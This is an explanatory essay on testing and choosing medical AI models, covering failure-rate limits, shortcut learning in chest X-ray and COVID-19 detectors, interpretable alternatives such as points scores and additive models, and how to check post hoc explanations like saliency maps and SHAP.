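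Prior knowledge can substitute for some test cases. In the simplest calculation, knowledge worth m clean cases lowers the upper limit from 3/n to 3/(n + m). Winkler and colleagues then try a richer version, for doctors who expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and are 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. The upper limit falls from 1.8% to 0.11%. An effect this large also calls for caution, because a vendor's optimism would lower the limit just as much as real knowledge.

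Materials engineers often have this kind of knowledge. They can load a part well beyond what it will bear in service and, if it survives, infer that it is safe at normal loads, because they understand how damage grows with stress. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually has no such measure of stress. A network that handles a blurry photograph correctly may still fail on a sharp one. It is therefore hard to justify treating a black box as if it had passed many more cases than it was tested on. Some extra cases can be justified for a model built on a known mechanism, if the mechanism is right.

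The 3 in 3L/b can also be criticised because it comes from a pessimistic limit. Winkler and colleagues think decisions should rest on everything that is known, not on a worst case. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 negatives. If the false-positive rate is set at its rule-of-three limit, the chance that she had the disorder is only 1.7%. With Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the rate, it is 5.3%. Using the pessimistic limit would therefore have understated the baby's risk by about two-thirds.

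If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the average estimate after n clean cases is about 1/n, and the model would break even at L/b cases, or 10,000 instead of 30,000. Other standard starting assumptions give half that estimate or even zero, so the average depends on a choice that the data can't settle. The stricter rule suits a vendor who has to convince a sceptical hospital, and the average suits a decision about one patient.

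An independent check also reduces the number of clean cases needed, by lowering L. If a second test catches 90% of the network's severe failures before they harm anyone, and a caught failure causes almost no loss, L falls to a tenth and 3,000 clean cases are enough. If the check also uses up half of the time saved, b is halved and the number rises to 6,000.

The 90% catch rate has to hold for the cases the network gets wrong, which may be harder than average. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently, because some inputs were hard for all of them. A dermatologist may catch 90% of melanomas in general but only half of those the network misses, since both struggle with pale ones. The clinic would then need 15,000 clean cases, not accounting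 for her time. It can estimate her catch rate on the network's misses by showing her known examples without the network's answer.

### How a clean count can mislead

This arithmetic assumes that the test cases are independent and representative. Independence is easy to violate. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and a network that misreads one X-ray will probably misread others from the same patient. The number of patients is a safer value for n.

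Unrepresentative test cases are a bigger problem. Suppose 1% of future patients are unlike anyone in the test, and the network fails severely on 1% of them. That is one severe failure per 10,000 uses, the most the stakes allow when L is 10,000 times b. The 30,000 clean cases would not reveal these failures because they include no such patients.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those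 two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The pneumonia network got its high score partly by recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and only 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. The pneumonia network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's.

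A feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease is called a shortcut. To test whether the hospital was one, Zech and colleagues put together five training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new cases from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
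| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network that scored lowest in the internal test did best in Indiana, and a hospital choosing among the five by internal score would have picked the one that did worst there. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain without the shortcut.

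COVID-19 detectors are an even clearer case. Several teams had trained them on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so a detector could use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector, using 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from the NIH. It lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. A second detector, trained on the Spanish images, also did much worse on images from the other sources, although its positives and negatives came from the same region.

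DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to see what the networks relied on. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image in one pair of X-rays, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a millionfold. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds. Simpler models lost just as much performance on new data, so a smaller network would not have solved the problem. Careful data collection may help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

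### Recent results outside the test set

These studies are old by the standards of the field, but newer models have similar problems. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several network designs across public X-ray collections and found that all of them performed well on the collection they were trained on and consistently poorly on the others. The drop in performance depended more on which two collections were involved than on the design. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that external tests of diagnostic software have sometimes found performance deficits as high as 24%, and that community hospitals mostly lack practical tools for checking a model themselves.

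A classifier with a good average AUC can still miss almost every case of a condition if its decision threshold is wrong for the hospital using it. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested a network trained on NIH images on a collection from another hospital. Its average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but with the threshold chosen at the NIH, its sensitivity for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The network still ranked patients with oedema fairly high, but almost none of them reached the threshold. For some other conditions, sensitivity rose. In the 2025 comparison, the networks typically kept their sensitivity but raised more false alarms. A hospital can't know in advance whether it will get more missed cases or more false alarms, so it has to check the threshold on its own cases.

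Models that use tabular data have the same difficulty. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a model's AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.717 on outside data, and its precision from 43.8% to 22.3%. The precision figures don't quite fit the paper's reported sensitivity, specificity and share of people with diabetes, which imply a fall from about 36% to 24%. Most of that smaller fall occurred because diabetes was rarer in the outside data (13.3% against 18.5%), which would lower precision even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

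A model can also perform worse on newer data from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of X-rays from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the set it was developed with, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a set that ran until January 2022.

A hospital that tests a language model on published case reports can't rule out that the model was trained on the answers, because vendors rarely publish all their training text. Recent cases from the hospital's own records are a better test.

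### Wrong labels and new versions

The strength of a test also depends on how accurate its labels are. If follow-up reveals only half of the melanomas that a network missed, 30,000 apparently clean cases provide only as much evidence as 15,000 with complete follow-up. Labels can also mean different things in different data sets. Software labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays from the radiologists' reports, and it counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. In the diabetes study, one data set used laboratory results and the other used self-reports. When a model performs worse on a new data set, differences in the labels may therefore explain part of the drop.

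Updates cause a different problem, because the cases without failures were run on the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long run without failures. Finding and fixing faults one at a time also gets slower over time. In one command and control system, reaching a given average time between failures took 22 times as much testing time as that average early on, and 70 times as much later.

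A hospital can rerun stored cases on the new version of the model in an afternoon, which is much better than not testing it. But if the vendor keeps adjusting the model until it passes those cases, the results no longer show how well it will do on new ones, so the hospital has to withhold some of the cases from the vendor.

### Which evidence counts for what

The kinds of evidence listed here are ordered from weakest to strongest by how well they predict what will happen to patients. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes a similar progression for surgical models and recommends that developers document the conditions under which a model fails, as well as its average performance.

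| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test: new cases from the hospitals that supplied the training data | The model learned more than its training cases | Whether it uses shortcuts that work only there |
| External validation: cases from other hospitals or periods | Whether the ranking and the threshold carry over | Shortcuts that work everywhere |
| Silent prospective running: the model runs on current patients, but staff don't see its output | Error rates under the clinic's own conditions | How staff would react to the output |
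| Randomised trial: chance decides which patients' care uses the model | Whether patients do better than with the alternative | Rare failures, other clinics and later versions |

External validation can make a model look better than it is. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise the angle of an X-ray and the patient's sex at new hospitals, so shortcuts may still have contributed to their performance on external tests. Medical care itself can be a shortcut. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations, in which models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team performed nearly as well as models that used the full health record. A model that predicts a patient is ill because a doctor has already ordered urgent tests will be accurate at every hospital without being useful.

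External validation can also be too harsh. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates outside patients who resemble the development data from those who don't. Prediction errors tended to be larger for patients who were less similar. A poor result elsewhere may therefore be weak evidence of how the model does on the patients it was built for, and a hospital shouldn't reject its own model on that basis alone.

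Silent running catches many of these problems, because the clinic can record each prediction before the doctors reach their own conclusion. But if the network flags a mole that the dermatologist clears, nobody takes a biopsy, so nobody learns which was right. The clinic has to arrange biopsies or later check-ups for at least a sample of these cases.

Of the four, only a randomised trial directly measures the benefit of using the model, including what people do with its advice. But a trial is usually too small to find rare failures. If a trial uses the model for 2,000 patients and none suffers a severe failure, the upper limit on the severe failure rate is 0.15%, which is enough only if L is less than about 667 times b. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that trials rank high as evidence, but note that they are slow and expensive, often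 enrol unrepresentative patients and quickly go out of date. They suggest weeding out implausible models before a trial begins.

So a hospital may need a large external test to put an upper limit on the rate of rare failures, and a smaller trial to find out whether the model helps. Once the model is in use, every patient whose outcome is followed up adds to the number of test cases. When the stakes still demand more testing than is feasible, Littlewood and Strigini see three options: use the system with limited confidence in its safety, don't use it, or openly set a less demanding requirement, at least at first. They consider the last a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and say engineers should not disguise it by claiming more than their tests can prove.

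## Building an interpretable model to compare

Even after testing a black-box model thoroughly, a hospital may not know whether it needs one. A points score or a small decision tree might perform just as well on the same patients, and the hospital can find out only by building one and comparing the two.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin expects interpretable models to match black boxes in most high-stakes decisions. Her argument has five main premises:

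1. When the data are a table of meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure, simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones.
2. An interpretable model helps its builders find mistakes in the data, and correcting them makes the model more accurate.
3. People can combine an interpretable model's output with facts that the model leaves out. With a black box, they can't tell how much to adjust.
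4. A post hoc explanation doesn't solve these problems, because it may not match what the black box computed.
5. An interpretable model takes more work to build, but in a high-stakes decision that work costs less than a flawed model.

She concludes that people should use interpretable models for such decisions and stop trying to explain black boxes. The premise about accuracy matters most, because if interpretable models were much less accurate, their other advantages would have to make up for the extra errors.

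Some of Rudin's evidence comes from comparing models on the same data. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules from court data in Broward County, Florida. They predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules have similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. COMPAS is fairly easy to match because experts designed it by hand, but Rudin adds that standard machine learning methods are no better at predicting re-arrest. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. An interpretable model predicted just as well and won a prize.

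Her evidence about finding mistakes comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with some records dating from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, and the most accurate models were small ones with meaningful variables.

COMPAS is also missing facts, since it doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is. The judge has to allow for that separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

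Rudin has worked on many high-stakes applications and says she has yet to encounter one that needs a complete black box. But she specialises in building interpretable models, and she accepts that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. A hospital without such a person may get a worse result than she would.

### Two possible mandates

Rudin proposes two rules that governments could adopt. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. The second, weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

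The ban is hard to enforce because nobody can prove that an equally accurate interpretable model doesn't exist. Rudin puts the burden on the company, but a company that searches half-heartedly can truthfully say it found nothing. The ban also wouldn't apply if the black box were even slightly more accurate. Rudin concedes that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful models.

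Under the reporting duty, nobody has to prove that no interpretable model is as accurate as the black box, and the hospital can judge whether the difference in accuracy matters. A vendor would still have an incentive to build a weak interpretable model for the comparison, though Rudin expects fear of criticism to limit this.

### How to build one

For rules and trees, Rudin's starting point is to look for the model with the lowest value of

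share of training cases misclassified + λ × size.

Size might be the number of rules, or the number of leaves (end points) in a tree. λ is how much accuracy the builder will give up to make the model one unit smaller. Suppose a tree with 5 leaves misclassifies 12% of cases and a tree with 12 leaves misclassifies 10%. If λ is 0.01, error plus λ times size is 0.17 for the small tree and 0.22 for the large one, so the small tree is better. If λ is 0.001, the totals are 0.125 and 0.112, so the large tree is better.

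This formula counts every error equally, which is dangerous when the disease is rare. If 2% of moles are melanomas and λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it removes at least ten errors per 1,000 moles, a number equal to half the melanomas. The builder should therefore weight missed cases and false alarms by the harm each causes.

Finding the best model is also hard. Older tree algorithms choose one split at a time and, as Rudin points out, might use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. CORELS found the best possible rule list for the Florida data in under a minute by using theorems to rule out most candidates without trying them. A comparison with a 1984 tree algorithm is therefore a poor test of what interpretable models can do.

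A points score needs whole numbers. Doctors often get them by trial and error, or by rounding the weights of a logistic regression, a model that converts a weighted sum of variables into a probability. Rudin says rounding tends to give inaccurate scores. Her group's algorithm, RiskSLIM, searches directly for whole numbers between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each item it includes. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by hand before he got help from the algorithm. In the five-item re-arrest score, each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

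An additive model gives each variable its own curve:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(breathing rate) + …

A doctor reads one number off each curve and adds the numbers up, and a standard formula turns the total into a probability. The curves can bend, so the model can fit a risk that is low at normal temperatures and high at both extremes. Logistic regression can't do that unless someone first splits temperature into ranges.

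For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare patches of a photograph with training images. The builder adds a layer to the end of an ordinary network, and the network learns typical patches, or prototypes, for each class. These networks are harder to train than ordinary ones.

### Why an accurate interpretable model often exists

Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four people describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f for which

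training error of f ≤ lowest training error + θ,

where θ is a small tolerance. If the best model is wrong on 10% of the training cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on 11% or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models under consideration that belong to this set.

A large Rashomon set is more likely to include a simple model. If 500 simple models were scattered at random among all possible models, and the Rashomon set took up 1% of the space, the chance that it contained at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If it took up 0.01%, the chance would be about 5%. Simple models aren't actually scattered at random, so Semenova and colleagues instead assume in their proof that the simple models can approximate the complicated ones well enough.

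To get a rough idea of the set's size without measuring it, Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods, such as a random forest and a neural network. If the methods perform about equally well without overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the training data), the set may be large, and it is probably worth searching for a simple model.

They also tried increasingly complicated models on 52 public datasets. In all 52, the training error fell and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio shrank. They found that the point where the error levels off is often a good place to stop adding complexity.

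Noise in the data is another reason to expect simple models to do well. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), anyone who suspects noise can expect this without knowing how much there is. Medical outcomes are usually noisy, because whether a patient dies depends on many things that no one recorded. Labels for photographs, such as whether one shows a sparrow, are far less noisy, which may be one reason complicated networks have such an advantage with photographs.

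These arguments don't guarantee that a simple model exists for a particular problem or that anyone can find it. The models in a Rashomon set can also give the same patient different predictions. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them, but she notes that some researchers disagree.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the most accurate models, which were neural networks, were never used on patients. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

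Another model in the project consisted of readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher.

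The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried about other patterns they couldn't see. If pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

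More testing on past patients would not have revealed the problem. The asthma patients in the test data also got intensive care, so the rule made the model more accurate, and would have done so at any hospital that treated asthma patients the same way. The rule becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses the model to decide who gets that care.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients, about 11% of whom had died. It had a curve for each of 46 variables and a heat map for each of ten pairs of variables. They also tried the method on a much larger dataset, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

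| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Boosted trees are a weighted sum of many small trees. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say the old networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them at about 0.86. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, describes the additive model as equal in accuracy to the best of those networks. The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 comes from the other dataset, for which Caruana and colleagues report no result for the additive model.

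The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and it learned similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed the last two in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect they have the same cause as the asthma pattern, since these patients may also get earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

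An expert can delete a suspect curve or redraw it. Each curve averages zero, so deleting one doesn't shift the average prediction. But the expert can't tell from the data how high the asthma curve should be, because so few asthma patients went without intensive care.

Experts can also correct only what they recognise as wrong. The predicted risk of death jumps at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could only guess why. They warn against reading the curves as causal effects. Their model for hospital readmission has more than 4,000 terms, far too many to read, so they look at the terms that matter most for each patient. Whether a model this large still counts as interpretable is debatable.

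The researchers could have tested the neural network by changing "asthma" from no to yes for the same patient and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. They could have checked each of the 46 variables this way, which slightly weakens the case against the network. Combinations of variables are harder to check because there are too many of them.

### Cases unlike the training data

Materials scientists often want predictions for compounds unlike those they already know. *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) tests how well an extremely simple model extrapolates in this way, using nine datasets. Six are about materials, including melting points, band gaps and the strength of concrete, and three are about other subjects, such as the weight of fish.

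The simple model was a straight line with a single input. To find that input, a program raised the original variables to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied between two and five of the results together. It did this 500,000 times for each split of the data and kept the combination that best matched the target in a separate validation set. One result for concrete was

(cement^½ × age^¼) / (fine aggregate^½ × water^(3/2)).

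An engineer can see at once that more cement and a longer setting time go with stronger concrete, and more water with weaker concrete.

Muckley and colleagues compared the line with a random forest and a small neural network that used all the original variables. They split each dataset ten times at random, so that most test cases resembled some training cases. They then split it ten more times by leave-one-cluster-out, which sorts similar cases into clusters and keeps whole clusters out of training. In the results, an error of 0 is perfect and an error of 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average:

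| | Random splits | Leave-one-cluster-out |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the line | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Typical error of the black boxes | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Comparisons in which the line did better | 13% | about 40% |

The line's error was twice that of the black boxes on familiar cases but only about 5% higher on unfamiliar ones, mainly because the black boxes got much worse. An error of about 0.8 isn't much better than guessing the average, so a laboratory should be wary of both kinds of model when it works with unfamiliar cases.

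The 40% is a share of individual comparisons, not of datasets. The line almost always won at predicting fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, but did less well elsewhere.

Two features of the study favoured the line. The black boxes ran on default settings, because Muckley and colleagues thought tuning might improve results on familiar cases but worsen them on unfamiliar ones. The program also chose the line's input with validation data that the black boxes never used. But an interpretable model can have more than one input, and an additive model might have done better than the line.

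All five authors worked for Citrine Informatics, which sells machine learning software for materials development, or for HRL Laboratories, a research company. It isn't obvious which result would have suited their employers. They published their code and data, so others can repeat the comparison with tuned models.

A short formula can also be hard to understand. One formula for the band gap includes the fourth power of one average and the cube of a ratio of others, and the search did not require formulas to make physical sense.

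### Where no interpretable model comes close

Images are the hardest case. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage in computer vision, where the data are raw pixels. Rudin and Carlson still claim that people can "pretty much always" find a model that is both accurate and interpretable, even in place of a deep network. Their claim holds only if the prototype networks count as interpretable, even though they learn their own measure of similarity. No model that a dermatologist can follow all the way from pixels to diagnosis comes close to the black box in accuracy. The same is true of the tasks that large language models do with free text.

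On the random splits for band gaps, melting points and formation energies, the linear model's error was about twice that of the black-box models. A laboratory that mostly works with familiar compounds would lose a lot of accuracy by using the linear model.

A model that is too simple can also mislead. Oviedo, Lavista Ferres and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Materials Science and Chemistry*, warn that if someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the model gives weight to irrelevant variables to compensate. Its weights are then easy to read but meaningless. Additive models are a common remedy because they can fit curved relationships.

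The medical and materials comparisons here date from 2015 and 2022, and both black-box and interpretable models have changed since. These comparisons are a good reason for a hospital to run its own, but the hospital can't use them to predict the result.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

Caruana's experts read their model before anyone used it. It is less clear that seeing inside a model helps people while they make decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight variables, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

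People who saw the two-variable model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. They didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-variable black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. In the third, everyone gave their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared.

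Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. In a fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights did worse again without the warning, but about as well as the others when they were warned.

The participants weren't experts, and the study covered only one type of model and one task. A doctor reading a familiar points score may do better, but a hospital can't assume that its staff will catch a model's errors just because they can see how it works. It may help to have staff write down their own judgement first, or to warn them about unusual patients.

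Reading the model did help the researchers. They designed the three-bathroom apartment because they could see that the model gave bathrooms too much weight. This fits the pneumonia case, where specialists also had time to study the model before anyone relied on it.

### A protocol for the comparison

Both models should get the same effort. Rudin notes that tuning one algorithm can change the results more than switching to another, and that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. The teams building the two models should therefore have the same data, time and access to clinicians. If one team creates a useful new variable, the other should get it too. Someone outside both teams should keep the test cases.

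A hospital can't fully make this comparison if it is buying a finished product. The vendor may have trained the product on far more patients than the hospital has, so if the hospital's interpretable model performs worse, the reason may be a lack of data. The hospital can ask the vendor to build an interpretable model on the same data, as the vendor would have to do under Rudin's reporting duty.

Clinicians should read the interpretable model before the final test and correct anything dangerous. A correction can lower the model's score on past cases. If they delete the asthma curve, for example, the model will predict past deaths slightly less well, because the asthma patients in the records got intensive care. The hospital shouldn't count that loss against the model.

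The models then need separate tests on ordinary and shifted cases. The shifted cases could come from another hospital, a later year or, for materials, a cluster left out of training. A black box that performs better only on ordinary cases may still be the right choice, but only for those cases.

The hospital also has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for a model that people can check. Part of the answer comes from the costs of the errors:

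tolerated gap = chance of a hidden fault × harm it would do × chance that readers would catch it.

In the earlier screening example, the black box found 10 more ill patients per 10,000 than the simple model and raised 396 more false alarms. Suppose a hidden fault like the asthma rule would cause 20 extra missed cases per 10,000, and clinicians would be certain to catch it in the simple model. Counting a false alarm as 1, the figures per 10,000 patients are:

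| Cost of a missed case | Black box's measured advantage | Harm from a hidden fault | Break-even chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 800 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 104 | 1,000 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 1,604 | 4,000 | 40.1% |

If a missed case is as bad as 50 false alarms, the hospital should prefer the simple model when it thinks the chance of such a fault is above about 10%. If a missed case is as bad as 200 false alarms, the chance has to be above 40%. If clinicians would catch only half of these faults, both thresholds double. Nobody knows the chance of a hidden fault precisely, but the table shows how high it has to be for the simple model to be the better choice.

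The black box's measured advantage is also uncertain. Suppose that, of the 100 ill patients, 14 were found only by the black box and 4 only by the simple model. The difference of 10 has a 95% range of about 2 to 18. If each missed case counts as 50, and we ignore any uncertainty in the false alarms, the black box could be anywhere from about 300 worse to 500 better. Since either model could be better, the hospital could start with the simple model and run the black box silently until it has enough cases to tell which is better.

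## Checking whether an explanation makes the black box safer

If the black box is more accurate than the interpretable model, the vendor may offer post hoc explanations so that doctors can see the reasons for each output and reject bad outputs. The hospital then needs to test whether the explanations accurately reflect how the model works, and whether doctors catch more of the model's errors when they see the explanations. It needs both tests because an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

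### How the common methods work

To make a saliency map, the software runs a photograph of a mole through the network and records the score for melanoma, f. For each pixel i, it then calculates |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which measures how strongly the score would change if the pixel's brightness xᵢ changed slightly, and colours the pixel according to the result. A variant called Grad-CAM does the calculation in one of the network's last layers, where each number summarises a patch of the photograph, so its maps are smoother but coarser. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 20 of those studies used Grad-CAM.

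A saliency map doesn't show how the network uses the coloured area. Rudin gives two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The map also shows only how the score responds to tiny changes in the pixels. If the score is already near its maximum, brightening one pixel may hardly affect it, even in an area that matters.

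LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the black box around a single case with a small interpretable model, called a local surrogate. The software makes many altered copies of the case, for example by hiding patches of a photograph or changing some laboratory values, and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few variables, to the black box's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in the formula are the explanation. LIME leaves out anything a weighted sum can't capture, and the result depends on how the software alters the copies and which ones it counts as close.

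SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a prediction among the variables, with a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of death from her age and breathing rate (the figures are invented):

| Variables included | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither (the average patient) | 10% |
| Age only | 20% |
| Breathing rate only | 16% |
| Both | 40% |

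Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 17 points. Breathing rate adds 6 or 20 points, an average of 13. Together they account for the 30-point difference between the average patient and this one. With ten variables there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually samples some of them or uses a shortcut.

A doctor who sees only the 17 and the 13 can't tell that 7 points of each come from the combination. On their own, age and breathing rate would add 16 points, not 30. The software also has to fill in the variables it leaves out, often with values from other patients, which can create combinations of values that no real patient could have. Cinà and colleagues note that deliberate attacks can fool SHAP, and that the recommended remedy is to keep these unrealistic cases out of the calculation.

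### Matching the output but not the reasons

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong about the black box in some cases. If it matched the black box in every case, it would be the same model, and the black box would be unnecessary. If a simple surrogate model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a doctor who can't tell which cases fall in the other 10% can't rely on the explanation for a particular patient.

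The hospital can partly fix this problem by running both models on every patient and hiding the explanation whenever the outputs differ. But two models can give the same output for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The linear model depended on race, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

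A surrogate may also agree with the network most of the time and still explain very little. In the table of 1,000 moles at the start, the network classified 884 as benign and flagged the other 116. A surrogate that called every mole benign would agree with the network 88.4% of the time without explaining any of the flags.

Rudin's argument applies less directly to saliency maps and SHAP, because they aren't meant to copy the model. A saliency map can show exactly how the score responds to each pixel, but a doctor who reads it as the reason for the diagnosis is making a mistake. Rudin suggests calling many of these outputs "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

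### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the actual reasons for the model's output. Nobody knows the true reasons to compare it with, so researchers test faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the explanation responds as it should.

The simplest test is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, which erases everything it learned, and remake the map. If the new map looks like the old one, the map was mostly showing the outlines in the photograph. Rudin warns that saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post hoc explanations, cite a study in which the methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. A map that passes this test depends on what the network learned, but may still describe it incorrectly.

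A deletion test involves covering the area that the map marks as important and running the network again. If covering the marked tenth of a photograph lowers the melanoma score from 0.90 to 0.30, but covering a random tenth lowers it only to 0.80, the map has marked something the network relies on. If both lower the score to 0.80, the map hasn't. But a photograph with a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the patch itself. Realistic edits are better, such as swapping the left-right markers on chest X-rays, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

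A developer can also test the map by deliberately planting a fault in the network. For example, she can train it on photographs in which every melanoma has a ruler beside it, confirm that it relies on the ruler, and check whether the map highlights the ruler. Adebayo and colleagues, cited by Hatherley and colleagues, found that explanations may fail to reveal this kind of shortcut.

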